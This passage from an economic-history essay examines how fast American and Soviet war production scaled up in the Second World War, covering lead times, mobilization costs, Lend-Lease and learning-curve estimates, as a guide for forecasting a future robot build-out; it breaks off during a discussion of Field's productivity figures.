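In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory of Consolidated Aircraft, which had designed the B-24 bomber and built each one largely by hand. He stayed up all night sketching an assembly line and then proposed to build a complete bomber every hour. A B-24 had 450,000 parts, compared with about 15,000 in a car, according to Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*.

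Ford's engineers found that Consolidated's drawings were incomplete and that some details existed only in the foremen's memories. They took two bombers apart, and a thousand tool designers worked around the clock for almost a year to draw the components. Construction of the plant began on 18 April 1941. *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the first parts to September and the dedication ceremony to 22 October. The first complete bomber was finished in September 1942.

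The first year of assembly went badly. The official count for 1942 is 24 complete bombers. Trainor reports 56, and says all were judged unfit for combat and sent to training, patrol or transport work. His figure may include sets of parts that Ford sent elsewhere for assembly, since his total for the whole war clearly includes them.

Sorensen had ordered hard steel dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into parts, because they worked well for car bodies. But they damaged the softer aluminium, and Ford had to scrap and redesign many of them. The plant was also 30 miles from Detroit, in an area with little housing. Workers slept in tents, garages and trailers, and in a typical month as many people quit as Ford hired.

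In early 1943 Ford and the air force agreed to make the design more predictable and leave more of the changes to modification centres. Ford also moved parts work to almost 1,000 other factories and suppliers. Progress was still so slow in September 1943 that the air force's Materiel Command seriously proposed a government takeover. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, and that year Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes than any other plant in the country.

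Willow Run delivered its first bomber 17 months after construction began, about the average for an assembly plant. The plant took almost two more years to reach its peak rate, and by then the air force had more B-24s than it needed and was cancelling contracts with other makers.

### The Detroit tank arsenal

The American army had 18 medium and 10 light tanks ready for combat when Germany's armoured divisions broke through in France. Locomotive builders took the first tank orders, but Knudsen thought they were too used to making a few heavy machines at a time. He turned to Chrysler and planned a new plant for it to run, because making tanks required a very different factory layout from making cars and it might not have been possible to adapt Chrysler's existing factories.

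The army signed the contract on 15 August 1940, and Chrysler delivered its first M3 tank on 24 April 1941, according to WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant*. Construction had begun in September, so the first tank came about seven months later. But by Pearl Harbor the plant had delivered only 500 tanks, fewer than 70 a month, according to TACOM (2014), a history by the army's tank command. The government then asked for 1,000 a month, and the plant expanded in March 1942. It built its last M3 that August and switched to the M4 Sherman, according to The American Automobile Industry in World War Two, an enthusiasts' website. TACOM says the plant lost no tank production in the switch. Monthly output peaked at about 900 in December 1942.

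Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures before it could produce the M3 tank in quantity. Tank makers had lower priority for tools than the navy and the Air Corps. Later, parts ran short. In November 1942 a lack of steel tracks left more than 10,000 tanks across the country unfinished on their due dates. Demand then became the limit on production. By 1943 the country's 16 tank plants could have built 7,705 tanks a month, but they never built more than about 4,000.

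The Detroit plant and another new government plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, together built 35,371 tanks, 40 per cent of the American total. Their record is better evidence of what mass-production firms can do in purpose-built factories than of what they can do by converting car plants.

### The Liberty ship yards

In December 1940 Britain ordered 60 simple cargo ships from two American yards that had not yet been built, one in California and one in Maine. The next month Roosevelt announced that the United States would build 200 similar ships of its own, later called Liberty ships. A new yard in Baltimore laid the first keel on 30 April 1941, launched the ship, the *Patrick Henry*, on 27 September and delivered it at the end of December. In 1943 American yards delivered more than 1,200 Liberty ships, about 100 a month.

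At first the number of slipways, the sloping berths on which workers built the hulls, limited output. The government added yards and slipways, and builders welded large sections elsewhere so that each hull spent less time on its berth. By 1942 the supply of steel plate limited output more than the number of slipways did. The ships used old-fashioned reciprocating steam engines because the navy needed the turbines and gears. The ships were slow as a result, at about 11 knots, but many ordinary engineering firms could make the engines.

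In the First World War, the United States set up an emergency shipbuilding corporation in April 1917, ten days after it declared war. The first steel ship under a new contract arrived about nine months later, in January 1918. The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took at least as long. But by the armistice that November, the corporation had delivered only 470 of the 2,312 ships it would eventually complete. The Liberty programme had much longer to build up before the Second World War ended, because it began eleven months before the United States entered the war.

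### Synthetic rubber

Before the war the United States bought almost all its rubber from plantations in Southeast Asia. The government began stockpiling rubber in June 1940, and in the spring of 1941 it ordered four small synthetic rubber plants, each designed to make 10,000 tons a year. Japan's conquests then cut off about nine-tenths of the natural supply, and by the spring of 1942 the government was aiming to make around 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year.

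Firestone produced the first bale from one of the four plants on 26 April 1942. The industry made less than 4,000 tons of the main general-purpose rubber that year, about 180,000 tons in 1943 and about 670,000 in 1944. The first increase was almost 50-fold because output started from such a low base, much as it did at Willow Run.

Although output started from almost nothing, a good deal was already known about making this kind of rubber. German chemists had developed it by the early 1930s, and American companies had worked on it before the war and agreed to pool their patents in December 1941. The slowest step was making enough butadiene, one of the two main ingredients. Plants that made butadiene from petroleum competed with aviation-fuel refineries for equipment, while plants that used grain alcohol were quicker to start and supplied most of it in 1943. An industry that had to invent its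 product first would presumably have taken much longer.

### Lead times compared

The dates below run from the decision to go ahead with each project.

| Case | Decision | First unit | Peak or near-peak rate | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run | January 1941 | September 1942 (20 months) | August 1944 (43 months) | Tooling, design changes, keeping workers |
| Detroit tank arsenal | August 1940 | April 1941 (8 months) | December 1942 (28 months) | Machine tools, then parts and falling requirements |
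| Liberty yards | January 1941 | December 1941 (11 to 12 months) | 1943 (2 to 3 years) | Slipways, then steel plate |
| Synthetic rubber | Spring 1941 | April 1942 (about a year) | 1944 (about 3 years) | Butadiene plants |

In all four cases, getting from the first unit to the peak rate took at least about as long as getting to the first unit. So when a new factory delivers its first robot, forecasters should not assume that mass production is a few months away.

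The comparison has limits. The cases are famous successes, so they may have been faster than the typical war plant. The Liberty ship and rubber figures cover whole industries, whose totals kept rising as new sites opened, while the other two describe single factories. Peak dates also depend on orders. Detroit, for example, might have built more tanks in 1943 if the army had wanted them.

### What the speed cost

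Some early output was defective, including Willow Run's first bombers. Many welded Liberty ships cracked because their steel turned brittle in the cold and cracks could start at the square corners of hatches. A few broke in two. Synthetic rubber overheated in heavy truck tyres, so these still needed some natural rubber.

The rush to deliver complete planes also left too few spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about one-fifth of its new planes for parts. Delivery counts from that period therefore overstate how many planes could fly.

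Keeping a design in production could mean building a weapon that was already out of date. The army labelled the M3 tank obsolete almost as soon as Chrysler began making it, but the plant kept building it for more than a year because the replacement was not ready. Changing a design, however, took a lot of labour. The first 372 changes to the B-24 took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, and a new nose turret in 1943 took another 260,000 hours in all. Still, the air force historians think freezing the fighter models of 1940 for mass production might have been disastrous.

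The injury rate in American manufacturing rose by roughly a third between 1940 and 1943, as factories hired many inexperienced workers and lengthened working hours.

The government also built plants it turned out not to need. By the end of 1943 it had closed four of the 16 tank plants. A New Orleans factory run by Higgins Aircraft cost more than $23 million and produced two cargo planes before the war ended.

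## How the Soviet Union raised arms output while losing territory

American factories expanded out of reach of German bombers, but the Soviet Union had to build its tanks and aircraft while the German army overran its main industrial regions. In 1942 the Soviet economy produced about a third less than in 1940, yet it made almost nine times as many tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery on armoured, tracked vehicles).

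### The arms industry before the invasion

The Soviet government had been preparing for a long war since the late 1920s. *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* (Mark Harrison, 1990) cites estimates that munitions output rose 70-fold between 1928 and 1941, while civilian industry grew 2.6-fold. The rise in munitions partly reflects a small starting base, but by the late 1930s the country was probably the world's largest arms producer. Its factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, according to Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2009).

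Harrison's *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* (1989) calculates that munitions output peaked in 1944 at four times the 1940 level and 10 to 11 times the 1937 level. These ratios imply average growth of 36 to 40 per cent a year from 1937 to 1940 and 41 per cent a year from 1940 to 1944, although the 1937 figure is less reliable. Average growth was therefore hardly faster in wartime than before, but most of the wartime increase came in the first two years, during the invasion.

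In the first five-year plan (1928 to 1932), Stalin put the ability to mobilize quickly ahead of a large stock of weapons. Ministries gave factories plans for switching to arms production, and the Kharkov tractor works in Ukraine was making tanks before it had to move. Harrison considers much of this planning superficial or fanciful, but it left managers and workers expecting to switch products if war came.

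The government also spent the mid-1930s forcing arms factories to adopt mass production. Engineers trained in workshop traditions kept improving approved designs, which interrupted production and meant a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. Harrison thinks the experience of mass production was more valuable than the weapons, because the army immediately lost a large share of them or found them unusable.

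The factories were badly placed for a war with Germany because expanding existing plants in the west and south had been quicker and cheaper than building in the interior. Soviet military doctrine assumed that the army would stop an invader at the border, and by the late 1930s it was dangerous to suggest otherwise, so nobody had a usable plan for evacuating industry.

### Moving industry east

On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up a committee to evacuate industry from the war zone. According to *Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992), three senior officials, Lazar Kaganovich, Aleksei Kosygin and Nikolai Shvernik, played the leading roles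 and largely improvised.

By the end of 1941 the Soviets had moved more than 1,500 enterprises. A smaller wave followed in the summer of 1942 as the Germans advanced towards Stalingrad. Nearly half the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia. The equipment filled about a million truckloads and may have amounted to an eighth of the assets of Soviet industry. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* puts the number of civilian evacuees at 17 to 25 million. That range covers all civilians, so it is a poor guide to how many workers moved with their machines.

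Officials had to guess when each plant should stop work and evacuate. If it left too early, the army lost weeks of output, and if it left too late, the Germans captured it. Troop trains going west had priority, so evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days, and thieves looted some of them.

Relocated factories varied widely in how long they took to restart. The Kharkov tractor works moved out in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Builders took 75 days in winter to re-erect a Moscow steelworks in the Urals. Other factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

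While so much machinery was in transit, arms output fell. Aircraft production dropped from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to just over 1,000 in the fourth. In December the factories delivered 39 per cent of the planned aircraft and 24 per cent of the planned aircraft engines. Monthly supplies of the T-34 medium tank and the KV heavy tank fell from 540 to 400. The annual totals, which rose in both 1941 and 1942, do not show this decline.

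The evacuation saved only part of the country's industry. Stalin ordered the destruction of any plant and stocks left behind, and the Soviet Union fought the decisive battles with no more than two-thirds of its 1940 capital stock. The relocated factories overwhelmed the power supply and transport of regions that were not ready for them. Harrison thinks that building in those regions before the war would have cost less, and he rejects the argument that the late move was justified because people would never have worked so hard in peacetime.

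### Tank production at Chelyabinsk

Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals, already had a large tractor factory. The government sent it the equipment from Leningrad's Kirov Works, and the combined plant became the basis of the Urals tank industry. Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* describes archive documents showing that 329 enterprises, or parts of enterprises, restarted in Chelyabinsk and nearby cities, substantially more than historians had assumed. In some places workers installed machines outdoors and built the factory walls afterwards.

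In the autumn of 1941 Stalin sent Vasily Emelyanov, an arms industry manager, to Chelyabinsk to get tank production going. Some turret parts had to be stamped on a heavy press. Workers had laid its concrete foundations but had not begun to install it, which Emelyanov estimated would take four to six months in peacetime. A colleague suggested bringing in camp beds and food so that the crew could work without the usual breaks. The managers agreed on a target of 17 days, and the press was running within a fortnight.

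The crew therefore worked roughly 9 to 13 times as fast as Emelyanov's peacetime estimate. The story comes from his memoirs, in a Soviet collection honouring the home front, so he may have exaggerated. It also covers a single task, and the press, foundations and crew were already in place. Working without breaks can shorten an installation, but it would have helped much less if the press still had to be designed and built.

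### Output while the economy shrank

The arms figures below come from Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000), and the farm output and gross national product (GNP) figures come from his *The Soviet Union* (1998). The steel and coal figures for 1940 are official Soviet statistics from Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000). Those for later years come from *Russian arms production*, a page on the enthusiasts' website WW2 Weapons. The two sites agree closely on 1945, the only year both cover.

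| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 29,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| Guns | 15,000 | 41,000 | 128,000 | 130,000 | 122,000 |
| GNP (billion roubles, 1937 prices) | 254 | 219 | 167 | 185 | 220 |
| Farm output (billion roubles, 1937 prices) | 70 | 44 | 27 | 31 | 45 |
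| Steel (million tonnes) | 18.3 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| Coal (million tonnes) | 165.9 | 151.4 | 75.5 | 93.1 | 121.5 |

Tank output tripled each year, on average, from 1940 to 1942 and then grew by only about 8 per cent a year. Gun output levelled off too. Aircraft output grew more slowly at first, by about 60 per cent a year, but kept rising until 1944.

In the United States, economic growth could account for most of the extra war output, but Soviet GNP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942. Real Soviet defence spending still rose 2.3-fold over the same period because defence's share of GNP rose 3.5-fold, from 17 to 61 per cent. The arms industry and the armed forces produced 38 billion roubles more in 1942 than in 1940, while the rest of the economy produced 125 billion less. Much of that loss resulted from the German occupation.

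These shares depend heavily on which prices a historian uses. Soviet officials put the defence share of national income in 1942 at 38 per cent in current prices but 57 per cent in prewar prices, because weapons became cheaper during the war while food prices soared. Harrison rebuilt the accounts at prewar prices from more than 250 series of physical output, because the official totals understated both the growth of arms production and the collapse in consumer goods.

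To compare the pace of different countries, Harrison fitted an S-shaped curve to the war production of each:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a share of its peak, t is the time in years before or after the peak, k is the ceiling that the curve approaches, a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets its steepness. Output takes 2 ln 9 / |b| years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. His values of b give 2.4 years for the United States, 3.3 for the Soviet Union and 4.4 for Britain in the Second World War. Soviet output was within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, a year and a half before German output began to level off.

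### Few designs and long production runs

In early 1944 the Soviet Union was making 5 types of artillery piece, 6 types of tank and armoured vehicle and 18 types of aircraft, while Germany was making 26, 18 and 42 respectively. Soviet factories built about 143,000 aircraft of only 23 models between 1941 and 1945, and one plant built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack planes. Eight large runs supplied three-fifths of the aircraft, while the other 62 runs averaged about 900 planes each.

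Long production runs helped to cut costs, and by 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940. The arms industry's workforce grew from about 1.8 million in 1940 to 2.9 million in 1944, while its output per worker tripled. Part of that gain may have been a recovery, because output per hour across Soviet industry had fallen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1941.

Harrison attributes the Soviet lead over Germany in arms output to mass production after ruling out other explanations. Soviet industry had about as many workers as German industry but was much less productive, Soviet farms used far more labour, and Soviet war plans were no more realistic than Germany's. The reasoning is plausible, but Harrison may have missed another explanation, and he calls the comparative evidence very imperfect.

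The Soviet army accepted the drawbacks of standardization, less variety and slower improvement, in return for large numbers of robust weapons that conscripts could use. German commanders, by contrast, kept asking for specialized equipment and frequent upgrades until 1944. The Soviet Union also produced hardly any warships, jeeps or military trucks.

### How mobilization went too far

According to Harrison, the Soviet government had to move resources into the war quickly in 1941, but within months it also had to avoid moving too many, because tank factories needed steel, coal, electricity and trains, and their workers needed food. Individual leaders with almost unlimited powers took whatever their own programmes required, and the civilian economy got what remained.

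Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to replace the army's losses while also replacing worn-out machines and keeping the population alive. The army and its stocks of weapons grew that year while the population and the stock of machinery and buildings shrank. Total consumption was half its 1940 level, and investment did not cover wear and tear. He judges that the country could have kept this up for at most a few more months.

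The same work includes a simple model of how such an economy could collapse. Harrison calls people who obey orders and work for the war effort "mice", and people who look after themselves by stealing food or state property "rats". The first few rats gain a lot at little risk. As more people steal, each has less to take and is more likely to be punished, so theft stops being worthwhile and a war economy can survive some of it. But each theft weakens the war effort and makes defeat more likely. Beyond some number of rats, people gain more from theft than from loyalty, so more mice become rats and the war effort collapses.

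By 1942 the loss of territory had reduced what loyal citizens could hope for and brought that threshold closer. Crowds had already rioted and looted in Moscow in October 1941 when they believed Stalin had fled, and some collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the land once the Germans came. Stalin made disloyalty more dangerous, and Hitler offered Russians almost nothing for it. The model explains how the country could have collapsed, but it cannot measure how close it came.

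The victory at Stalingrad, a partial recovery of civilian output and larger Allied deliveries relieved the pressure in 1943. Planning became more orderly that year, which Harrison regards as a result of military success rather than its cause. The crisis is not visible in the tank figures for 1942, so judging whether a surge can last also requires looking at steel, power and food.

### Coercion and hunger

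The average working week in industry rose from 41 hours in early 1940 to 54 or 55 in 1942. The state could send people who left war work without permission to prisons and labour camps, and it sentenced hundreds of thousands of them. But prisoners did little of the arms production. Of the 853,000 workers whom the government moved into the arms industry in 1942, 68,000 were forced labourers. Most other forced labourers worked in construction, logging, mining and farming.

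Fear of punishment only partly explains how hard people worked. Lateness and illegal quitting remained widespread despite the penalties, and in construction, military discipline gave poor results where managers neglected morale. Hundreds of thousands of housewives, students and pensioners volunteered for war work. As people learned how the Germans treated those they conquered, more became willing to resist.

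Control over food was probably more important. In the First World War, Russian peasants kept their grain because industry no longer made anything for them to buy, and hunger in the towns helped bring down the government. The collective farms Stalin imposed from 1930 let the state take its share of the harvest first. The state took 38 per cent of the grain in 1940 and 47 per cent of a much smaller crop in 1942. Soldiers and arms workers had enough to live on, mainly bread, while people in the countryside went short of food. Harrison nonetheless calls collectivization a disaster in peacetime, when it contributed to a famine that killed millions.

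The number of people working on collective farms fell from 35 million to 15 million between January 1941 and January 1943. On one farm near Moscow, eight or ten women harnessed themselves together to pull a plough. Official rations adequately fed only soldiers and workers in the most hazardous jobs, so everyone else depended on vegetable plots, farm produce and the black market. In 1942 one in five prisoners in the labour camps died of hunger, cold and overwork.

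Of the roughly 26 million Soviet citizens who died because of the war, more than 13 million were people of the occupied territories and about a million died in and around besieged Leningrad, so the total does not measure the harm done by mobilization. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely in 1942 on the Soviet side of the front. Food would have been short there whatever the government did, because Germany held much of the best farmland, but the decision to give arms production priority helped determine who went hungry.

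### How much Lend-Lease mattered

British and American aid added about 5 per cent to Soviet GNP in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons and had stopped the Germans outside Moscow before much aid arrived, which supports the view that the aid made little difference. But Stalin told Nikita Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost the war without it.

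Soviet arms output had almost reached its peak by the end of 1942, when aid was still small, so Lend-Lease cannot explain most of the initial surge. It much better explains how the country kept production at that level. The Allies sent metals, fuel, food, vehicles and communications equipment, including a million miles of telephone cable. Soviet factories could concentrate on tanks and guns partly because the Allies were supplying trucks and radios.

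Percentages of GNP also make the aid look less important than it was. In 1943 the Soviet Union had resources worth 204 billion roubles, including 19 billion from abroad, and spent 113 billion on defence, leaving 91 billion for everything else. If defence spending had stayed the same without the aid, civilians and civilian industry would have had a fifth less that year, when people were already starving, and about a tenth less in 1942. The government might have cut arms production instead, which would have left the army with less.

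Harrison concludes that aid made a collapse less likely in 1942, though nobody can say by how much, and that it helped only because the Soviet state could use it effectively. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s was also about 5 per cent of the region's output, and its results varied greatly between countries.

### The Soviet surge beside the American one

American tank output grew faster in percentage terms, multiplying by 4.6 a year from 1940 to 1943, but it started at 309 tanks a year. Annual Soviet output started at 2,800 and rose by almost 22,000 in two years, with less steel each year. A country can therefore expand one kind of production very quickly without a growing economy, idle workers or safety from attack, if it already has the designs, the machines and people who know how to use them.

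The evacuated plants give some idea of how much time those assets save. New American aircraft assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, whereas the Kharkov works was delivering tanks seven weeks after it moved. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a first delivery is not full production, but the gap is large enough to suggest that making new tools and settling a design took the American plants much longer than putting up a building and installing machines.

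Forecasters should be careful about applying the Soviet growth rate to a peacetime programme. The government cut household consumption per worker by about two-fifths, and people bore it partly because defeat meant enslavement or extermination. An AI working through willing firms would have no comparable way to make the public accept such cuts. Its robots would not need food, but the factories that built them would still need steel, electricity and transport from the rest of the economy. Shortages of these nearly stopped Soviet arms production in the winter of 1941.

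## How much came from learning and how much from added labour and machines

Like the Soviet arms industry, the American aircraft industry roughly tripled its output per worker during the war, but it added far more workers. Its workforce grew about 21-fold between January 1940 and December 1943, and the weight of planes it delivered each month had grown about 63-fold by March 1944. A 63-fold increase is about six doublings, of which added workers account for 4.4 and higher output per worker for 1.6.

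This division is rough, partly because some workers in January 1940 were making civil planes. But it matters for forecasting, because a future programme might repeat the wartime gain in output per worker without having millions of people to hire. Output per worker can rise because people get better at the job, have more machinery or work longer hours, or because the product changes. Economists disagree about how much each contributed during the war.

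### The learning curve

The learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as cumulative output rises. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, trace the idea to the engineer Theodore P. Wright, who studied airframes in 1936. Wright proposed that the cost of making a given model in a given plant falls as a power of the number made. For labour, the formula is

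unit labour = a × N^(−b)

Here a is the number of hours the first unit takes, N is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. Each doubling of N multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). If hours fall by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The table shows the hours per plane when the first plane takes 100,000 hours.

| Plane number | Hours |
|---|---|
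| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 47,700 |
| 100 | 22,700 |
| 1,000 | 10,800 |
| 2,000 | 8,700 |

On this curve, labour per plane falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. The second plane therefore takes 20 per cent less labour than the first, but after the thousandth plane the same saving requires another thousand planes. Ford's Willow Run plant had delivered 24 bombers by the end of 1942, 1,315 by the end of 1943 and 5,306 by the end of 1944, so the hours per bomber would have fallen by 72 per cent in 1943 and by 36 per cent in 1944. Much of the fastest learning at a new plant is another base effect, because cumulative output doubles quickly when it starts near zero.

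Learning cannot sustain rapid growth without added labour. If the workforce stays the same size, the rate of production is proportional to N^b, so it grows with elapsed time raised to the power b/(1 − b), which is about 0.47. A plant that had been running for one year would not double its rate of production until 4.3 years after it started, and would not double it again until after 18 years.

Learning adds more to output when the workforce is also growing. If the workforce grows at a steady rate g, output eventually grows at g/(1 − b). A workforce that doubled every year would then multiply output by 2.8 each year instead of by 2. Learning would supply a share b of the growth, or about a third, and added labour would supply the rest. In the aircraft industry, higher productivity supplied 1.6 of the six doublings in output, or 27 per cent. That is close to the predicted share, although practice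 was not the only reason productivity rose.

Wright ran American aircraft production during the war, and the government often used his formula when it negotiated prices with manufacturers.

### Practice and equipment in the shipyards

Liberty ships became a standard example of learning because many yards built nearly the same ship in large numbers. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate practice from added inputs with a production function, a formula that relates a yard's output, Q, to its capital, K, and labour, L:

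Q = A × K^α × L^γ, where A = N^b × e^(rt)

The exponents α and γ set how much extra capital and labour raise output. Productivity, A, depends on the number of ships already built, N, and changes over time, t, at a rate r. Rapping attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning by individual workers and by the yards as organizations.

Estimating how much shipyards learned requires a good measure of capital. If a yard buys better cranes while building its first fifty ships, an economist whose data omit the cranes will mistake their effect for learning, because equipment and experience grew together. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records to get better investment figures and found that including them changed the estimated rate of learning. Lafond and colleagues read his results as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated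 learning, and that output per worker rose mostly because the yards had more capital.

Thompson also found evidence that the yards had achieved part of the productivity gain by lowering the quality of the ships, some of which cracked at sea. A forecaster should not count hours saved through less careful work as learning.

A 1945 study by the economist Allan Searle found that the rate of improvement varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard. This suggests that management mattered, and that building a given number of ships did not automatically produce a given saving.

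### Practice and the passage of time

Even with good figures for capital, a falling cost curve does not prove that practice caused the fall. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can raise output. Costs may also fall because a plant adopts methods developed in other industries, which it could have done however few units it had made. When output grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in almost a straight line over time, so the effect of practice is very hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes with time.

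A model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how large the error could be. Unit cost, c, depends on both cumulative output and time:

c = c0 × N^(−b) × e^(−rt)

Here c0 sets the starting level. Suppose demand grows by itself at a rate d and also rises by ε per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. Someone who fits cost to cumulative output alone will then find a slope of

−(r + bd) / (rε + d)

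If the true b is 0.2, outside improvements are 5 per cent a year, demand grows 30 per cent a year and ε equals 1, the estimated slope is −0.31. An analyst would conclude that practice cuts costs by almost 20 per cent per doubling of cumulative output, when the true figure is 13 per cent.

Lafond and colleagues argue that wartime production largely avoids these problems. The armed forces ordered weapons according to what they needed in battle, and officials cared more about speed than price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose, levelled off and fell, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate. Ford's production of one armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling.

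The researchers assembled monthly labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late costs for 523 military products, and price indices for War Department contracts. They then estimated how much of the fall in each was associated with cumulative output and how much with the passage of time.

| Data | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the total fall linked to time |
|---|---|---|
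| Labour hours, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 14 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Contract prices, seven branches of procurement | 7 per cent | 54 per cent |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as did an earlier version, that practice and outside progress contributed to lower costs in "roughly similar proportions". For labour hours, a simpler model with no time trend gives the same result Wright had found, a 20 per cent fall for each doubling of cumulative output.

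The results behind these averages varied widely. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices, partly because most of the hours data come from the fast-improving aircraft industry. Another likely reason is that plants were adding machinery, which saves labour but costs money. A forecaster who applies a labour-hours curve to total cost will probably overestimate the saving. The army's prices rose for ordinary goods such as clothing, which factories had been making in quantity for years.

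The evidence from contract prices is also weaker than it appears in the table. When the estimate allows for a separate time trend in each branch of procurement, the effect of cumulative output disappears, although the margin of error is wide. The results for labour hours are much more robust.

### Learning by necessity

Military needs may have determined how many bombers the country built, but officials chose which plants built them. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) argues that they favoured plants they expected to deliver quickly. In his data, production lines with more experience had already been more productive the year before. Part of the traditional learning curve could therefore reflect plants that were already productive getting more orders. This also casts some doubt on the labour-hours estimates of Lafond and colleagues, since most of their aircraft data come from individual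 plants.

Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, digitized the monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-and-model combinations that he calls production lines. They record the hours spent on the last plane delivered each month, the floor space in use and the length of each shift. Counting hours per plane avoids having to put a price on each aircraft.

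To find out how extra orders affected productivity, Ilzetzki looked for changes in demand that came from military strategy rather than from a particular plant's efficiency. In August 1943, for example, the air force lost 60 of 376 bombers on a raid on Schweinfurt, in Germany, which was beyond the range of its fighters. The loss strengthened the case for fighter escorts, so the military needed more fighters, whichever plants made them. Ilzetzki predicted the demand on each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of plane.

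He found that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by a similar amount. If that ratio held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26 per cent, and the plant would still need almost 60 per cent more labour and capital.

Ilzetzki uses "learning by necessity" to describe his finding that productivity gains were larger where capacity was tightest. In plants that had been using their capital most intensively early in the war, extra demand raised output per hour by about 60 per cent more than in other plants, and TFP by twice as much. An earlier draft, *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (Ilzetzki, 2020), found that plants with spare capacity responded to new orders by using more of it.

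The busiest plants had more reason to change how they worked. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for mentions of new mass-production methods, and found that nearly half of the aircraft plants had adopted some by the end of the war. Plants that had produced more in the past adopted more new methods, but only if they were already using their capital heavily. After demand rose, these heavily used plants also sent more work to feeder plants, which made parts such as wingtips. Across the industry, the median share of hours worked in feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

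Managers also had to keep people at work. In late 1943 the median plant lost about 7 per cent of its working hours to absenteeism. Companies offered bonuses, childcare and buses, and sent nurses to visit absent workers at home. When demand rose, absenteeism increased less in plants with long working weeks than in others. Ilzetzki takes this as a sign that managers acted when the pressure was greatest, though he can't show directly that their measures worked.

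Longer operating hours do not explain the gains. The median plant was running at 52 per cent of its round-the-clock capacity at the end of 1942, and that share fell over the next year as production surged. The average working week fell from nearly 50 hours to about 45. Equipment seems a less likely explanation here than for the shipyards, because allowing for each plant's investment in machinery hardly changed the result.

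The comparison between busy and less busy plants is less reliable than the main result, because strategy did not determine which plants were busy at the start. The busy plants tended to be older, for example. Adjusting for age made the difference slightly larger, but some other advantage could still explain it.

### Whether the gains last when orders fall

Lafond and colleagues find that the current rate of production has almost no effect once they account for time and cumulative output. Ilzetzki finds nearly the reverse, with the effect of cumulative output fading quickly once he accounts for current production. He warns that he cannot cleanly separate the two in his data because they rise together.

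When a programme slows down, a plant should keep most of the gains that came from practice, as Ford's armoured-car line did, but gains that depended on pressure may stop growing. The economist Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped rising when production of the B-17 bomber was scaled down. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in their wider data, so practice probably had some lasting effect. But Ilzetzki's evidence makes it unlikely that practice alone produced the gains.

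### Field's case that productivity fell

While aircraft plants were learning, American manufacturing as a whole may have become less productive. Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, which would have left it about a tenth lower. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year, after rising by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

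The calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output, giving capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

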